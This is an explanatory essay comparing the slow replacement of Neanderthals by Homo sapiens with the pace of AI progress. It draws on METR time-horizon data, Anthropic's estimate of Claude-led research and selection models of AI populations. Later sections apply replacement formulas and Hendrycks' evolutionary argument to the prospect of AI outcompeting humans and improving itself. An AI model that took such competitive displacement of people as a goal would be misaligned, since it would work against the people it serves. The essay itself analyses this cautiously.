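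*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* comes to a similar view of Spain and Portugal. Its simulation uses the climate and known archaeological sites to estimate where each population could have lived, then lets groups grow, move and interbreed. Neanderthals had mostly retreated to pockets along the coast and were already declining when *Homo sapiens* arrived. Heinrich Event 5, a severe cold period about 50,000 years ago, probably sped up the decline. The team tried three scenarios, from an early Neanderthal extinction to a late one, and the two populations did not meet in most of the simulations, according to Archaeology Magazine. Where they overlapped, in Cantabria in the north, the simulation allows for 2 to 6% mixed ancestry.

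The simulation's results call for caution because it estimates where Neanderthals could live from where archaeologists have found their tools. If sites in the interior are missing because few people have looked there, the retreat to the coast may partly result from this lack of searching. Iberia is also a poor guide to the rest of Europe because it lay at the far end of the newcomers' route.

Recent simulations suggest that *Homo sapiens* caused the replacement across the continent as a whole. Climate scientist Axel Timmermann, whose simulations also support this explanation, argues that climate was not the main cause. ZME Science reports his reasoning that over 300,000 years, Neanderthals had already survived more dramatic climate swings than those at the time they vanished.

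In November 2026, Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo published a much larger set of simulations in *Science Advances*, covering Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago (Sawczuk, 2026, *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales*). They used past climates and animal populations to estimate how many people each area could feed, then varied the number and distribution of *Homo sapiens*. When *Homo sapiens* stayed few, Neanderthals survived in 98% of runs, even through severe environmental change. Extinction became much more likely when *Homo sapiens* multiplied and spread. Competition for food could be enough to cause extinction, without better technology or direct violence. Neanderthals did better when their groups stayed in contact.

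*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) sorts its 15,520 runs into branches by outcome and conditions. On one branch of 12,982 runs, Neanderthals died out in 98.2%. That figure partly reflects which scenarios the researchers chose to run, so it can't be read simply as the odds that Neanderthals faced. The study does show that much depends on the number of newcomers. It doesn't explain why *Homo sapiens* became numerous, because their numbers were among the things that the researchers varied. Shultz and colleagues see the same gap in the migration model.

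### Working back from the dates

The table works backwards from three possible lengths of the replacement to show how much the length can reveal about the cause, if the models are roughly right. The second column uses the formula for a mixed population. The third uses the line of bands, assuming that neither side has an advantage and that a band's lifetime is 20 years.

| Length of replacement | Advantage needed if the populations were mixed | Bands on each side if chance did it all |
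|---|---|---|
| 2,000 years | 0.11 | 10 |
| 5,000 years | 0.05 | 16 |
| 10,000 years | 0.02 | 22 |

Every length of time in the table is consistent with a modest advantage or none. The advantages in the second column are probably too low, because newcomers who had to cross a continent would have needed a larger one to replace the Neanderthals in the same time. The numbers in the third column look too small for the whole of Europe, unless each "band" stands for a cluster of groups that lived and died together. Chance without migration therefore seems the least likely explanation. But a steady supply of migrants could have replaced the Neanderthals without an advantage, so we can't tell from the slow pace whether *Homo sapiens* were better at anything.

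The residents can have poor prospects even when the pace is slow. With an s of 0.02, the replacement takes 11,500 years, but it still happens unless something changes.

Part of the slowness came from the length of human generations, not from the competition itself. The formula measures time in generations, and a human generation is about 25 years. Mice can produce a new generation in about ten weeks, so a replacement among them with an advantage of 0.05 would take the same 184 generations but only 35 years.

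## Could anyone living through the replacement have noticed it?

Although the replacement lasted thousands of years, people living through it might have noticed part of it. A person might have seen the newcomers without noticing that they were becoming more common, or noticed the increase without realising that it would end in a Europe with no Neanderthals.

Neanderthals left no writing, and we can't tell from their tools and bones what they thought of the people replacing them. But we can estimate how much of the change they could have observed. Many probably noticed newcomers, and some probably noticed that they were losing land, but it is hard to see how anyone could have detected the trend across Europe.

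### How small the average change was

In a mixed population, the newcomers' share p rises by about s × p × (1 − p) per generation, where s is their growth advantage. The rise is fastest when the newcomers are half the population, because p × (1 − p) then reaches its maximum of 0.25. With an s of 0.05, the share rises by at most 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points, per 25-year generation. When the newcomers are 10% of the population, it rises by less than half a point.

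Suppose a Neanderthal of 60 clearly remembered being 10. At the fastest stage, the newcomers' share would have risen from 50% to 52.5% in those 50 years. Among 100 acquaintances, that means two or three more newcomers, but chance makes such a count vary by about five in either direction. To be reasonably sure of the rise, the person would have had to count about 3,200 people in childhood and another 3,200 in old age, and some estimates put the entire Neanderthal population at only a few thousand.

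The changes in births and deaths behind a slow decline would have been just as hard to spot. In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) simulated a Neanderthal population with birth and death rates based on those of living hunter-gatherers and great apes. They then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, and treated the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000. A 2.7% cut was enough to end the average simulated population within 10,000 years, and an 8% cut ended it in about 4,000 years. The 8% cut amounts to roughly one child fewer for every 15 women.

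The smaller cut was less certain to cause extinction than this suggests. About a quarter of the simulated populations died out with no cut, about half with the 2.7% cut, and 93% with the 8% cut.

A rise in infant deaths would have been similarly hard to notice. April Nowell, an archaeologist quoted in Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?*, cites research in which a 1.5% fall in infant survival could lead to extinction within 2,000 years. A band of about 25 people might have had one birth a year, and in Degioanni and colleagues' model, 28 of every 100 infants die before their first birthday even in a stable population. A 1.5% fall in survival would then add about one death every 90 years, and the parents would have had no reason to think that death was part of a trend.

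Anyone who lived through a catastrophe, by contrast, would have noticed it. When Degioanni and colleagues cut adult survival by 10% in their model, to represent an epidemic or a war, the population collapsed extremely fast.

### DNA from the last Neanderthals

Two genetic studies from 2026 bear on whether late Neanderthals lived in a population that was visibly failing.

A study of Meuse Basin Neanderthals from 49,000 to 40,000 years ago, published in *Nature* by Alba Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, found almost no mating between close relatives. Day and other journalists describe 27 individuals, but the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026), reports 27 remains from at least 11 people.

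Even mating between first cousins, which leaves long identical stretches of DNA in their children, was rare. Earlier Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains, by contrast, had lived in small, isolated groups where relatives often had children together. The team also had one very complete genome from a woman who lived at Goyet cave about 45,000 years ago. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *No signs of genetic poverty among the last Neandertals of North-Western Europe* (2026) reports that her genetic diversity was no lower than that of earlier Neanderthals, and that harmful mutations were not building up over time.

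Benjamin Peter, quoted by Day, said that the population did not seem to be dying out, which fits this picture. Trouble finding a partner is one of the few symptoms of a shrinking population that a person could notice directly, and young Neanderthals in the Meuse Basin could apparently still find partners outside their own families.

That doesn't rule out a decline, because genetic diversity falls slowly. A population loses about 1/(2N) of its diversity each generation, where N is its effective size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate. Effective size is usually well below the headcount. At an effective size of 500, a thousand years would remove only about 4% of the diversity. If the sample contains just 11 people, or about one for every 800 years, it could easily miss a late collapse. Ana Marín-Arroyo, quoted in Science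 Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity*, says only DNA from other regions can show whether the Meuse Basin was typical.

The other study suggests that numbers did fall. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) studied mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. They added ten new sequences to 49 published ones. Of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences, from Spain to the Caucasus, all but two belonged to a single maternal lineage, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Older Neanderthals had belonged to several lineages. The researchers infer that Neanderthals retreated during a cold period, probably to south-western France, and that the survivors' descendants later spread back across Europe.

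In an estimate based on 25 of the sequences, the effective population size began dropping quickly about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago, shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared. This estimate depends on a single stretch of DNA, so it is less reliable than one from whole genomes would be.

The two results are compatible. The woman from Goyet lived about 500 years before the decline began, so her genome could not show it. Neanderthals in the Meuse Basin may also have survived while others further away disappeared. Both teams agree that Neanderthal diversity was low to begin with, though Cosimo Posth, a co-author of the mitochondrial study, thinks this low diversity left them less able to survive disruption (Kuta, 2026, *What Killed the Neanderthals?*).

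The decline that geneticists call rapid could still have been imperceptible to those living through it. The period from 44,500 to 42,000 years ago spans 100 generations. If the population fell to a tenth of its size in that time, it shrank by about 2.3% per generation, or roughly half a person in a band of 25.

### Meetings and local losses

But a band can't lose half a person, so the decline would have been uneven. If there were 100 bands, a fall of 2.3% per generation could mean that two or three of them vanished every 25 years while the others stayed the same size. Most people would have seen no change, except for the neighbours of a lost band, who would have seen a big one.

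Krist Vaesen, quoted in Wageningen University's *Neanderthals possibly responsible for their own extinction*, explains that a small population can last a long time and then suddenly vanish by chance. One group could also replace another at a site quickly. At Grotte Mandrin, one group's last fire and the next group's first were at most a few years apart. A band that lost its valley would have known it, but an average for the whole continent combines such losses with thousands of uneventful years elsewhere, which makes the process look smoother than it was for anyone in it.

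Interbreeding is the best evidence that the two populations met. Bossoms Mesa says in Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* that several early modern humans had a Neanderthal ancestor only a few generations back. No one has yet confirmed a Neanderthal with a recent modern human ancestor. Chris Stringer suggests in Day's article that fertile Neanderthals were moving into *Homo sapiens* groups, and that their own groups couldn't make up the loss. If he is right, Neanderthal families would have known who had left, even if they didn't know how often this was happening elsewhere.

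Carles Lalueza-Fox, a geneticist who did not take part in the Meuse Basin research, offers another explanation in the same Live Science article. *Homo sapiens* groups may have accepted children of mixed parentage while Neanderthal groups did not. If so, Neanderthals would have noticed the newcomers and treated them as a different sort of people. But pregnancies with mixed parentage may instead have failed more often in Neanderthal mothers, or the few Neanderthals with usable DNA may not happen to include anyone of mixed parentage.

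Some Neanderthals may never have met a modern human. The Meuse Basin population shared Europe with *Homo sapiens* for up to 500 generations, according to the Institute of Natural Sciences, yet researchers found no modern human DNA in it. This is weak evidence that the two groups kept apart, because people can meet without having children. The case is clearer in regions that Neanderthals left before *Homo sapiens* arrived. The last Neanderthals there could have noticed that they were few, but they would not have seen any modern humans.

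### Why local experience could mislead

A Neanderthal who saw a valley change hands would probably have learned little about which population was replacing the other. The simulation by Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, which places bands in a line, allows a rough estimate. If *Homo sapiens* have a fitness of 0.55 and bands last 20 years, the border between the two populations moves about once every 20 years. *Homo sapiens* win an average of 11 out of every 20 moves, and Neanderthals win the other 9.

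Someone who lived beside the border for 60 years would see about three moves. There is a 43% chance that most of them would favour the Neanderthals, so nearly half of these observers would conclude that the Neanderthals were gaining. A tally would need about 270 moves, or 5,400 years, to have a 95% chance of showing the right direction. By then, the replacement would be more than half over. These figures come from a very simple model. A larger advantage would make the direction clearer, but the model already gives the observer an unrealistically good view of the border.

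Changes in climate would have made the replacement even harder to notice. Stringer told National Geographic (2014) that the climate could switch in less than ten years, so a Neanderthal could see familiar animals and plants disappear within a lifetime. Hungry hunters might reasonably, and in some places correctly, have blamed the missing reindeer.

A longer memory would not necessarily have helped Neanderthals predict the end either. Some early *Homo sapiens* groups had come to Europe and then died out or left. If Fotiadou and colleagues are right, Neanderthals had also recovered from a severe contraction some 20,000 years earlier. A Neanderthal with perfect records of these events might have forecast another recovery.

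### What the next generation takes as normal

Even a loss that everyone notices can be forgotten when the people who remember it die. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem among fisheries scientists and called it shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of scientists measures losses against the fish stocks at the start of its own career. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, so that generation uses a lower baseline. Each generation therefore sees only a modest part of the total decline.

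Fishers show the same pattern. In Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach nets recognised one species of shark as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there (*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*). The beginners were too young to have seen the sea before the decline.

To measure the effect, researchers have to separate it from ordinary forgetting. In generational amnesia, older people remember the past correctly but younger people never learn what it was like. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw and come to think things were always as they are now. Both make people underestimate the change. An accurate record of past conditions helps researchers tell the two apart, because they can check older people's memories against it.

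Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, had such a record for ten British bird species. They surveyed 330 people online. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020), participants ranked the birds they recognised by how common each species was at the time of the survey and how common it had been when the participant was 18. The researchers compared the answers with long-term bird counts.

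All age groups had similar views of the present, but older people's views of the past agreed better with the counts. If personal forgetting were the main problem, older participants should have done worse because they had more time to forget, though a few participants did show signs of personal amnesia. Older people were also more likely to think that three of the declining species needed conservation, so the difference in memory may affect what people are willing to do.

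*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the largest review of such research. It covers 73 studies with 77 measures of how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, perceived environmental change. The direction was clear in 64 cases, and in 55 of those (86%) older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or perceived more change. The share was highest for depleted resources such as fish, at 22 of 23, and lower for climate, at 24 of 31.

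These counts show how often the effect appears but not how large it is. In Alaska, the share of people who thought water had become worse or scarcer was more than 70% lower among the young than among the old, while some other studies found almost no difference. All the studies questioned people of different ages at one point in time rather than following the same people for decades, so the age gap might partly reflect other differences between generations. Older people may remember the past as better than it was, and most of the studies had no detailed records to check their memories against. Studies that found no effect may also have gone unpublished.

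There is also some direct evidence against the effect. Jones, Turvey and Papworth later studied environmental managers, and *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* reports that experience made no significant difference to how abundant the managers thought birds were, had been at their peak, or ought to be. The researchers calculated that even if a larger sample revealed an effect, it would be too small to matter much in practice. One plausible reason is that managers can look up old bird counts instead of relying on what they saw when they were young.

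Neanderthals had no counts to look up. Nobody knows whether they told stories about lost hunting grounds, or how long any such stories lasted. If they were anything like the people in these surveys, the generation that lost a valley would have remembered it, but their grandchildren, 50 years later, might have thought the remaining land was all they had ever had. A change of 1.25 percentage points per generation would have stayed hidden even if nobody forgot anything. Shifting baselines matter more for the sudden local losses, which people could have noticed. People can also get used to a change within a few years, well before a new generation grows up.

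## How fast is AI changing, measured on the same scale?

The replacement of the Neanderthals in Europe took between 80 and 300 human generations, depending on which group of newcomers the count starts with. The best-known record of AI progress starts in 2019, so it covers less than a third of one generation.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps that record. It tracks the "time horizon", which expresses the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do as the time those tasks take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

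1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes people.
4. The task length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The model usually finishes them several times faster, and it can't do every two-hour task. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

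In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. These rates multiply the horizon by 3.6 and 6.9 a year, respectively. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months.

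At one doubling every 130.8 days, a human generation would contain about 70 doublings. A time horizon that started at 12 hours would reach a hundred million times the age of the universe. So long before a generation has passed, either the trend must slow or the measure must stop being meaningful.

In May 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, shows how quickly models approached that limit. It gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model at the end of that year, made before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That release came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the estimated horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, though the essay warns against taking the 12 hours literally.

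The doubling time seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that stretches all the horizons equally doesn't change how long they take to double, but an error that grows with task length could. This might happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

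### How much better is twice as long?

Even an accurate doubling time doesn't show how much more capable the models have become. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

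Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, has a similar problem. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The top score rose 66 percentage points in 22 months, or 7% of a human generation, though the use of tools makes the two scores not quite comparable. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now reach the top of the scale within months on tests meant to challenge them for years.

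Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can tell whether a model that scores 74% is nine times as capable as one that scores 8%. Test scores can usually show which of two models is more capable, but not by how much. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on an AI test could be a trivial improvement or an enormous one. *General capability* gives the example of scientific breakthroughs, where going from never making one to making one occasionally matters far more than improving the success rate after that.

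Lewis seems right about this, and it rules out any claim that AI is improving faster than *Homo sapiens* did by a specific multiple. There is no scale of ability for the hominins either, only the working assumption that little changed. The AI measures do support the weaker claim that models have repeatedly become able, at intervals of months, to do things their predecessors couldn't.

### AI's share of the work at one company

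A third measure is the share of AI research that AI itself performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish this figure for their own research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

"Led" has a specific meaning here. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic used the research group Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. At level 5, the AI works alone, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached this level. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

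Anthropic produced these figures by collecting about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and grouping them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic's own model was therefore judging how much of the company's work it did. The jump may also look more abrupt than the change in people's working days, because a task counts only once it moves from "collaborates" to "leads", and many tasks could have been just short of "leads" in February.

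METR has looked at the same company from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding as being that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

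METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much difference a new model makes. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, and were randomly assigned help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment was a small pilot with a single task, of a kind that suits AI because the result is easy to time.

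### Ability and use

None of this shows how fast AI is spreading through the economy. The use of a technology can lag far behind its performance in tests. This lag is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve, because companies must first build useful products, then people must learn to use them, and finally organisations must change how they work.

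Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Its benefits were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

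Several findings from late 2026 still fit their view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's ranking of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

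*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between extrapolations of METR's chart and the length of the real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google, using data from inside both companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take less than two years at METR's pace since 2023. If Naam is right about the gap and real work improves at the same pace as test performance, real work is about two years behind, or 8% of a human generation. Naam thinks real work is improving more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026. If so, the delay will lengthen, but a few months of data can't show by how much.

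Revenue, a rough indicator of diffusion, has grown faster than the electricity comparison would suggest. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic's annualized revenue (roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's was over $40 billion. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that growth sped up in 2026, though one would expect it to slow as a market fills up. One possible reason is that AI agents for programming became good enough in late 2025 to be worth paying for. If so, adoption may depend less on steady improvement than on when a model becomes useful for a particular job.

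Even so, the two companies' combined revenue is only about a thousandth of the world economy. As the title of Willison's post indicates, many customers prefer cheaper tools to the most capable model, so tests of the best model will overstate the ability of the AI most people use.

Anthropic's 26% is also evidence about diffusion, because it describes what people hand over to AI in practice. It shows that adoption can take months in a company that builds the tool and employs some of its most eager users. A hospital or a tax office would probably take much longer.

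Forecasts of more advanced AI vary widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) when AI would outperform top professionals, defined as those at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. This milestone is demanding because a single profession where AI lags could delay it by decades. It also concerns what AI is able to do, so widespread use could come later.

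Mowshowitz, by contrast, says that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from being able to improve itself without human help, but adds that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck. That is a different milestone, and AI could reach it without being better than the best lawyers or diplomats.

### Three clocks

The gap between these forecasts is huge for anyone planning a career, but small compared with the time it took for the Neanderthals to be replaced. The table shows the forecasts in calendar years, human generations of 25 years, and AI generations, assumed here to last six months each.

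| | Calendar time | Human generations | AI generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement in Europe, from lasting settlement | 2,000 years | 80 | – |
| Replacement in Europe, from the earliest date for Ranis | 7,500 years | 300 | – |
| One doubling of METR's time horizon | 130.8 days | 0.014 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 74.2% | 22 months | 0.07 | 4 |
| Median expert's date for AI better than top professionals | 24 years from 2026 | 1 | 48 |
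| Diffusion as slow as electricity's | 40 years | 1.6 | 80 |

Even on the slow view, in which AI spreads at the pace electricity did, it will take only a fiftieth as long as the shortest estimate for the replacement of the Neanderthals in Europe.

If an AI generation lasts six months, forty years is 80 AI generations, and the shorter replacement in Europe took 80 human generations. The match is a coincidence, since a different length for an AI generation would give a different number.

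The six months come from the middle of a range in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a paper by two MIT researchers that models AI systems as populations under natural selection. The paper defines an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass during each human one. The two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would put AI at the top of that range. A definition based on copying would give much higher numbers.

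Lo and Zhao work out what selection could do in that time. Suppose two types of AI compete, and one loses 5% of its growth each cycle to something that doesn't help it multiply. Its numbers relative to the other type's fall by 5% each cycle, so after 50 cycles they are 0.95^50, or about 0.077, times what they were. If the two types began with equal numbers, the slower-growing type would then make up about 7% of the total. This takes 25 years at six months per cycle, while two human populations with the same 5% difference would need 1,250 years.

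Selection can be slow even when generations are short. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI population took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to the mix of behaviour that selection favoured, which is 300 to 1,100 years at six months per generation.

The favoured type takes longest to catch up with a rival when it starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The expected time is at least ln(1/z)/d generations, where z is its starting number as a fraction of the rival's and d is its growth advantage per generation. A type that starts at a hundredth of its rival's numbers, with an advantage of 0.01, needs about 460 generations, or 230 years. Lo and Zhao present their results as theoretical conditions and say the underlying quantities are difficult to estimate.

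### The replacement formula on a faster clock

Both types in that example are AI. The formula used earlier for *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals gives a replacement time of 9.2/s generations, where s is the newcomer's growth advantage over the resident per generation. The table converts this into calendar time for three generation lengths.

| Length of a generation | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 |
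|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 23,000 years | 4,600 years | 2,300 years |
| 6 months | 460 years | 92 years | 46 years |
| 1 week | 18 years | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |

With an s of 0.05, the replacement takes 184 generations in every row, which is about three and a half years if each generation lasts a week.

No one has measured s for AI against humans. It isn't clear what to count, since AI systems and people don't come in comparable units. Lo and Zhao count AI by computing power, defining one individual as enough to run one copy of a standard model. The table shows how the time scale changes with the length of a generation and is not a forecast about AI.

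It also assumes that each generation brings its own gain, so that twice as many generations a year means twice as much progress a year. That may not hold for AI. If the number of AI systems can grow only as fast as factories supply chips, and this gives them a growth advantage of 0.10 per year, the replacement takes 92 years whether engineers renew the systems every six months or every week. More frequent renewal would only divide the same yearly advantage into smaller steps.

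Improvements in AI could matter more than the length of a generation. If s starts at 0.05 and rises by 10% with each six-month generation, replacement takes about 16 years instead of 92. The Neanderthal models keep s constant, which is reasonable for two populations whose abilities changed slowly but hard to justify for software that developers keep improving.

The closest thing to a recorded replacement curve for AI is Anthropic's estimate of who leads its research. Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so the ratio of Claude-led work to all other work grew at least 35-fold. In the formula's terms, that is more than a third of the way from 1% to 99%. But the estimate covers tasks at one company, and the people who used to lead them may have moved to other work.

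## Does the difference in speed make the comparison irrelevant?

The best reason for ignoring the Neanderthals when thinking about AI is that their replacement and the rise of AI may differ in speed because different things are happening in them. If so, the slow process can be a poor guide to the fast one.

A hominin population could change its inherited abilities only through births and deaths. If *Homo sapiens* had an inherited advantage over Neanderthals, it spread because slightly more of their children lived to become parents. AI developers, by contrast, train a model toward a target, test it and correct it, and they can put an improvement into every copy at once.

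The populations facing replacement also differ. People can count AI systems, argue about them, pass laws and learn new trades while the change is happening. Neanderthals could also learn, and they taught their children to make stone tools, but they could hardly respond to a trend across the continent that none of them could see. Their fate may therefore show only what happens to a population that makes no deliberate response. In the same way, death rates from pneumonia in 1900 are a bad guide to a patient's chances today, because doctors now have antibiotics.

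### The same process on a faster clock

The argument that the comparison is still relevant starts from the replacement formula. If the newcomers' growth advantage s stays above zero, they eventually take over, and the length of a generation affects only when that happens.

Hendrycks gives an evolutionary version of this argument. Evolution takes thousands of years to change a species drastically, but Hendrycks thinks the same amount of change could happen to a population of AI systems in a year. The argument relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

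1. Individuals vary.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires DNA or a minimum number of years. Web browsers meet all three. Within a few decades, users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. Hendrycks argues that AI can change quickly and still keep enough resemblance between versions, because each version has to resemble only the one just before it, and a year can contain a great many versions.

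This is a good argument that selection among AI systems could be fast. But it concerns which AI systems outcompete other AI systems, not whether AI replaces humans. Hendrycks also accepts that the process could be stopped, because selection needs competition and unprecedented global coordination could prevent that competition.

The formula is also about growth, which is not the same as intelligence. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists some objections to the idea that the more capable side wins. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them. Powerful countries colonised weaker ones, most of which eventually became independent. Elephants and beetles barely compete for food or space, whereas in the formula one population's gain in share is the other's loss. Anyone applying it to AI has to show that AI and humans compete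 for the same things, such as land, energy or jobs.

### If only one side speeds up

A film played faster ends the same way because everything in it speeds up equally. For a faster replacement to end the same way, the newcomers' advantage per generation would have to stay the same, and the residents would have to respond within the same number of newcomer generations. If AI generations get shorter and people take as long as ever to respond, the outcome can change.

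Hendrycks doesn't calculate how much this matters, but the formula gives a rough idea. In the earlier example, residents learn from newcomers, who start at 1% of the population with an advantage of 0.05 that halves every 50 generations. Here, the advantage halves every h generations instead.

1. The advantage shrinks toward zero, so the newcomers' total gain is limited. On a logarithmic scale it comes to 0.05 × h/ln 2, or about 0.072h.
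2. To become half the population, the newcomers need to multiply their ratio to the residents by 99, a gain of ln 99, or about 4.6.
3. The residents therefore keep their majority if h is less than about 64 generations.

The table converts those 64 generations into calendar time.

| Length of a newcomer generation | Longest time residents can take to halve the advantage and keep their majority |
|---|---|
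| 25 years | 1,600 years |
| 6 months | 32 years |
| 1 week | 15 months |

If residents need 20 years to halve the newcomers' initial advantage, they would keep their majority against newcomers with six-month generations but lose it against newcomers with one-week generations. The initial advantage is the same in both cases, so knowing which group has it isn't enough to predict which group wins.

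These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast people could reduce AI's advantage. But the calculation shows why "evolution, only faster" is an incomplete description, because the outcome depends on how fast the residents respond compared with how fast the newcomers spread. Archaeologists can't measure the Neanderthals' response.

### Selection, learning and search

Responding can also change the kind of process it is. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt when its environment changes.

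In the model, each individual chooses between two actions. In some generations only the first action produces offspring, and in the others only the second does. A lineage whose members always chose the same action would die out the first time that action failed. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, the share of members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that the first action succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best mix of actions, and the rest follow the old one. The table shows how many generations the population needs, on average, to recover 99% of the growth it loses by not following the new best mix.

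| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inherited behaviour is fixed, and better-adapted individuals leave more descendants | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best mix each generation, and their descendants inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Individuals also generate variants of themselves and keep the best one before learning | 6.2 |

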